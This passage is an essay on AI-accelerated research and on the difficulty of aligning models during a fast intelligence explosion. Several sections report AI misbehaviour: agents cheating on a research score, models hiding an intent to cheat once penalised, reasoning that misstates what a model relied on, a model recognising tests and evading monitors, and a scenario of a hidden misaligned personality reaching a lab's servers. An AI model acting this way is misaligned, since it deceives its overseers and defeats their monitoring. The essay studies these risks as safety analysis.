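If the acceleration does come mainly from AI, it is evidence against a severe compute bottleneck. Anthropic's research labour and progress both sped up while its computing power stayed on trend. If unlimited labour could only double the research input, as at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, algorithms could hardly be improving three times as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the result rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument. But he always found it more plausible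 that compute would become a limit somewhat later, and the assessment can't exclude that. He now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

### Anthropic's threshold and Google's steady trend

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speedup from AI below a factor of 2. But a confidential version, which METR read, gave a central estimate only just below 2. Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it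 thought an overestimate more likely than an underestimate. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore largely a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

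A month earlier, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research, although AI had automated some parts of it. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company's internal index of AI ability had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code by then, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

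Both companies' accounts of themselves could be accurate. Anthropic may have handed more of its research to agents, or it may have started from a slower baseline, as nostalgebraist suspects. Google DeepMind's position has also become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's most senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index that a company has tracked over time, but he may have been referring to newer models.

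### More code and better experiments

Aschenbrenner's letter of 24 November uses METR's estimate and several figures from the labs. 晓静 reports that agents at Anthropic work 19 hours for every hour a researcher works, and that the company's engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. OpenAI has about 8 days of agent work for each day of human work, up from 0.7 in May 2025.

These figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than research. Aschenbrenner reportedly concedes that 50 times more code has brought only about twice as many experiments. An argument by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, helps explain the gap. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and the rest of the job was a strict bottleneck. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could complete only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much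 code. A much larger increase in code means that AI has also sped up other parts of the job, or that people now produce a lot of code they once wouldn't have bothered to write. The modest rise in experiments suggests that the second explanation accounts for a good part of the increase.

Twice as many experiments could still yield far more than twice the progress if AI chose them better. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI chooses experiments in *TasteVal*, published in October 2026. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, models and 24 recruited experts designed experiments and drew conclusions. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, which separated research judgement from programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

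In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could get at least ten times as much out of their compute as people do. *TasteVal* supports the direction of that claim, and comparing the model with the best of many attempts makes the result more impressive. But eight tasks are a small sample, and a lab most needs to know which ideas will still work in a full-sized training run.

### The November letter and the 2024 timetable

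Aschenbrenner infers from the labs' figures and METR's estimate that algorithms are improving at 2 to 3 times their old pace, and from this that AI as a whole is improving at 1.5 to 2 times its old pace. His median forecast for 2027 is three years' worth of progress, with a range of two to six years. Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding, so he stands to profit if others come to share these expectations.

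The essay's slower schedule uses "1.5 to 2 times" for how much AI speeds up research work in 2026/27, while the letter uses it for overall progress, which includes hardware. Because the two are easy to confuse, the table puts both on the same two scales. The figures in italics are conversions, which assume that hardware still adds half an OOM a year and that algorithms used to add the same.

| | Pace of algorithms | Overall pace |
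|---|---|---|
| Essay, 2026/27 | 1.5–2 | *1.25–1.5* |
| Letter, late 2026 | 2–3 | 1.5–2 |
| Essay, 2027/28 | at least 3 | *at least 2* |
| Letter, 2027 | *5 (range 3–11)* | 3 (range 2–6) |
| Essay, 2028/29 | at least 10 | *at least 5.5* |

On this comparison, Aschenbrenner thinks AI is ahead of the slower schedule he gave in 2024. The top of his range for 2027 would be a full intelligence explosion by the essay's standard, a year early. METR's figure of 1.9 is closest to the overall pace, but it measures benchmark scores, and nobody has shown that those scores rise in proportion to effective compute. If they do, algorithms at Anthropic are improving about 2.8 times as fast as before, near the top of Aschenbrenner's estimate for the present.

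He has also moved his dates earlier. With 95% of Anthropic's research and development automated by November 2027, he expects automated researchers better than people by the end of that year and superintelligence in 2028. This matches the essay's simplest timetable, which doesn't add a year or so for the hardest part of the job. He also expects AI to speed up hardware growth from 2028 by helping to design chips and build factories and data centres, whereas the essay's calculation kept hardware on its old trend.

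Anthropic's research is still far from 95% automated. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic also removed the analysis behind that finding.

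On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who shares office space with Aschenbrenner, published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, in which he shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, if not further. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had improved so quickly at mathematics. AI may improve more easily at mathematics than at AI research, because a computer can check a proof, whereas a lab often has to pay for a large run to find out whether a training method works.

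Ege Erdil, who had estimated the returns to research effort from chess software, still expects full automation to take much longer. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, his median estimate was 2040, but he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

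## 2024 to 2026: Alignment with little time to learn from mistakes

Developers have so far made AI models behave mostly by trial and error. They release a model, find out where it lies, cheats or helps people it shouldn't, and try to correct this in the next one. This iterative alignment takes time, and an intelligence explosion would leave very little. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, the essay's chapter on aligning AI much smarter than people, Aschenbrenner is optimistic that the technical problem can be solved. He is much more worried about having to solve it during an intelligence explosion.

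### When people can no longer judge the output

RLHF works only if the people who rate a model's behaviour can tell good from bad. Aschenbrenner imagines a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. A human rater asked whether the code contains a security backdoor would have no idea, so training couldn't reward safe code or penalise unsafe code. Aschenbrenner saw the beginnings of this problem in 2024, when labs already had to pay expert software engineers to rate ChatGPT's code.

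Aschenbrenner is concerned with whether a model will obey even basic constraints, such as not lying, not breaking the law and not copying itself out of the data centre. He treats the choice of its values as a separate question. Suppose a lab uses reinforcement learning to train a model to run a business and make money. Fraud sometimes makes money, so the model may learn to commit it, and people who can't follow what the model is doing can't train it to stop.

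In Aschenbrenner's forecast, RLHF stops working in the same few months that the consequences of a failure grow from a chatbot saying something rude to an escaped system hacking the military. If progress were slow, a lab could hope to encounter alignment failures one at a time, while they were still minor. After a decade's worth of research in one year, the models may also have new architectures and will probably no longer reason in English, so lessons about the old designs may not apply.

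During the explosion, a lab would have about 10 weeks instead of 12 months to test and correct its models over each OOM of effective compute. Suppose it needs three months to notice, understand and fix a failure. Effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.8 in that time at the slower pace, and the fix would probably still work. At the faster pace, it would grow by a factor of about 18, which is nearly half the OOMs between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

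A lab can still learn something from each intermediate system, and it could do far more testing in ten weeks if automated researchers ran the tests. But some failures only appear after months of use, and Aschenbrenner expects people to keep making the most important decisions. They won't make those decisions any faster than they do now.

### A plan in two stages

Aschenbrenner calls his plan "muddling through". In the first stage, people align systems that are only somewhat superhuman. These first automated AI researchers would already be better than people at coding and mathematics but would be built much like today's models. He compares aligning them to a smart high-schooler supervising someone with a doctorate, and aligning a true superintelligence to a first-grader supervising that person.

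Aschenbrenner doesn't expect any single alignment method to be enough. Judging work is often easier than doing it. He needs months to write a paper, for example, but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is good. AI assistants can extend this advantage, such as by pointing a human reviewer to one suspicious line among a million. He doubts they would help much if the system under review used concepts people don't have, as if it had invented quantum physics and its supervisors knew only Newtonian physics.

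For those cases he relies more on generalization. A lab can train a model to be honest on questions that people can check, and study whether it stays honest on harder ones. There is some precedent, since RLHF with only English examples also tends to improve a model's behaviour in French. He would also look for signs of lying inside the model, read the reasoning it writes out before answering, and deliberately plant bad behaviour in models to see whether safety training removes it. (In early experiments of that last kind, some of the planted behaviour survived.)

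In the second stage, millions of the systems that people have learned to trust would do the alignment research for their successors, using a large share of the lab's computing power if necessary. Before each further OOM, Aschenbrenner wants "extremely high confidence" that the methods will still work. In case they fail, he adds layers of defence, such as isolated data centres, constant monitoring and restrictions on what models can do and how labs train them.

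In a year of 5 OOMs, the lab would have to reach that level of confidence five times. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on measuring alignment and on labs showing restraint, but he wrote in 2024 that the science of measuring alignment was "still in its infancy" and that no lab had shown much willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

Safety researchers replied within days. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that superintelligence could be 5 to 15 years away, but thought the idea of a controllable one was far more speculative. He wanted governments to halt development internationally. Zvi Mowshowitz collected this and many other responses, along with his own, in *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions* (2024). Mowshowitz thought people would have to get alignment right on the first try. He gave only a 20%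 chance that it is an ordinary engineering problem, even a very hard one, and a 5% chance that constraints people can understand would be enough to control a superintelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Bensinger's institute, gives the clearest reason for "first try". He argues that people can observe a failure and learn from it only up to some point, after which a failure kills them. Whatever they learned before that point has to keep working afterwards, and they can't test whether it does. In a comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he stresses that this holds even if AI improves continuously, because passing through every intermediate level doesn't turn a fatal mistake into one that people can learn from.

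The post he was commenting on, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, is about a book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. They compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings more rewards but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Barak objects that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest such a threshold, and that the book dwells on failed nuclear reactors and spacecraft and leaves out those that worked. Experience with AI so far is useful evidence on how well fixes carry over from one generation to the next, but it can't show that there is no fatal threshold, because no system has yet been powerful enough to cross one.

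Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), grants that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would seize power if it had a real chance. But he argues that people often predict behaviour they haven't tested. Before handing his friend Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him. Researchers might also be able to study a superintelligence directly if it couldn't take over immediately. This is a good answer to the claim that experiments are useless, but it depends on someone taking the time to study the AI and on the AI not manipulating the tests. Carlsmith considers such manipulation a crucial problem.

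Aschenbrenner is optimistic and thinks deep learning often generalizes in benign ways, but like his critics, he warns against extrapolating from current models to vastly superhuman ones. His plan only requires lessons from current models to carry over to the first automated researchers. He and his critics therefore disagree largely about whether AI can become capable enough to solve the rest of the alignment problem before it becomes so dangerous that a mistake is fatal.

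### Can AI that nobody fully trusts do the research?

Aschenbrenner himself asks why a lab should believe what its AI reports about alignment if it isn't sure the AI is aligned. Richard Ngo, a former colleague of his at OpenAI, described how this could go wrong. In his scenario, a model develops a second, misaligned personality during training and learns to hide it. The lab then puts the model to work on its own code, which gives that personality access to the lab's servers.

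Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, meaning secretly working to gain power. If automated researchers arrive soon, they will probably resemble those models and may not scheme either. Their early arrival could therefore make the first stage of Aschenbrenner's plan easier, even though the rapid progress afterward makes the second stage harder.

Honest AI can still do bad research, and people may not notice. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. They can check much of the work on making AI more capable by whether a number, such as a benchmark score, goes up. A lot of alignment research is more like ordinary science, in which researchers run experiments and argue about what the results mean. But some of it, such as an overall argument that a system is safe to build, is more like philosophy, where no experiment settles the question and experts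 often go on disagreeing.

He would automate the experimental part first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists who don't know string theory can use the model to reproduce them. If they can, the same way of working with AI may let people judge other research that is beyond them.

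Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are less confident. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, they argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive, because alignment involves many tasks that are hard to judge. A lab might then release a misaligned system by accident. Carlsmith's approach reduces this danger, but somebody still has to turn thousands of experimental results into a judgement about a system more capable than any in the experiments.

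Alignment research may also fall behind capabilities research. Aschenbrenner worried that alignment has fewer trustworthy measures of success. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's essay adds that a company can always use measures such as revenue to see whether its AI is more capable, and can try again after a failure. Simon Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* (2026), also expects automation to speed up capabilities more than alignment. If so, faster research widens the gap, and a lab can close it only by slowing its capabilities research.

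### What a lead in the race would buy

*Situational Awareness* urges the United States to stay ahead of China even though a race makes it hard to slow down, and critics saw a contradiction. Aschenbrenner, who read a draft of Mowshowitz's reply, confirmed that he doesn't want a close race, which he thinks would almost certainly end badly. He wants the United States to have a large enough lead that it can use part of it for safety. He considers Bensinger's proposed halt impractical because China would never agree to proceed cautiously and any treaty would be too easy to break.

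If the leader is six months ahead and uses the whole lead to slow down a one-year explosion of 5 OOMs, the explosion takes 18 months, and the average time per OOM rises from about 10 weeks to 16. Getting back to 12 months per OOM would require a four-year lead. Months with millions of automated researchers may be worth much more than ordinary ones, but only if those researchers can do the alignment work.

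Mowshowitz offered odds on this, but warned that they were loosely held and not consistent with one another. He gave perhaps a 40% chance of solving the engineering parts of alignment with several extra years, a large lead and plenty of resources, and about 10% with little time and no existing solution. Even a large lead helps only if the leader recognises the dangerous model before building it and is then willing to stop.

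He also feared that the essay could help cause the race it warns about, by persuading governments on both sides that cooperation is hopeless. Ngo likewise thought that a reckless race was much less inevitable than Aschenbrenner claimed. Aschenbrenner's answer to critics who prefer a treaty is that nobody knows how to get one. But his own plan needs a lead that is large, secure and actually used for safety work, and calling for a race makes each of these conditions less likely.

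### The plan in late 2026

The first stage of the plan has had one striking success. Aschenbrenner was part of the OpenAI team (Burns and colleagues) that introduced *weak-to-strong generalization* in 2023 as a way to study how people might supervise AI smarter than themselves. The team used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much this training closed the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers.

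GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. A training method that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task most relevant to RLHF.

In April 2026, Anthropic described in *Automated Alignment Researchers* an attempt to have AI agents do this research. Human researchers had spent a week tuning existing methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. Aschenbrenner hoped to automate this kind of work. However, some agents found ways to cheat on the score, and the agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a full-sized production model. The task also had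 a single number to improve, which makes it the easiest kind of alignment research to automate.

The leading models still reason in readable language, though they might have stopped by now, and developers use other models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. But the text isn't always a faithful record of the model's reasoning. When Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it. In the same year, as Carlsmith notes, Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for writing down its intention to cheat can teach it to hide the intention and keep cheating. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model recognises tests and, in some tests, greater skill at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

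The second stage requires high confidence, and the best outside check on a lab suggests that nobody has it yet. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

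A safety case that depends on limited abilities is a poor foundation for a fast transition, because it gets weaker with every new model. A few weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If effective compute is also growing twice as fast, the company has about six months for each order of magnitude instead of twelve.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a way to give labs more time. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November 2026 that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise, but a lab could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal is close to Aschenbrenner's demand for confidence before each OOM, except that it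 would also bind competitors. Without such an agreement, a lab that stopped to collect evidence would fall behind.

An agreement of this kind needs a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and doesn't capture much of what makes models capable. Aschenbrenner had the same difficulty with unhobbling, which he couldn't express as effective compute. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Aschenbrenner wanted labs to delay one form of it, which rewards a model only for the outcome of long tasks, for as long as possible. He thought this form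 was much more likely to give models dangerous goals of their own.
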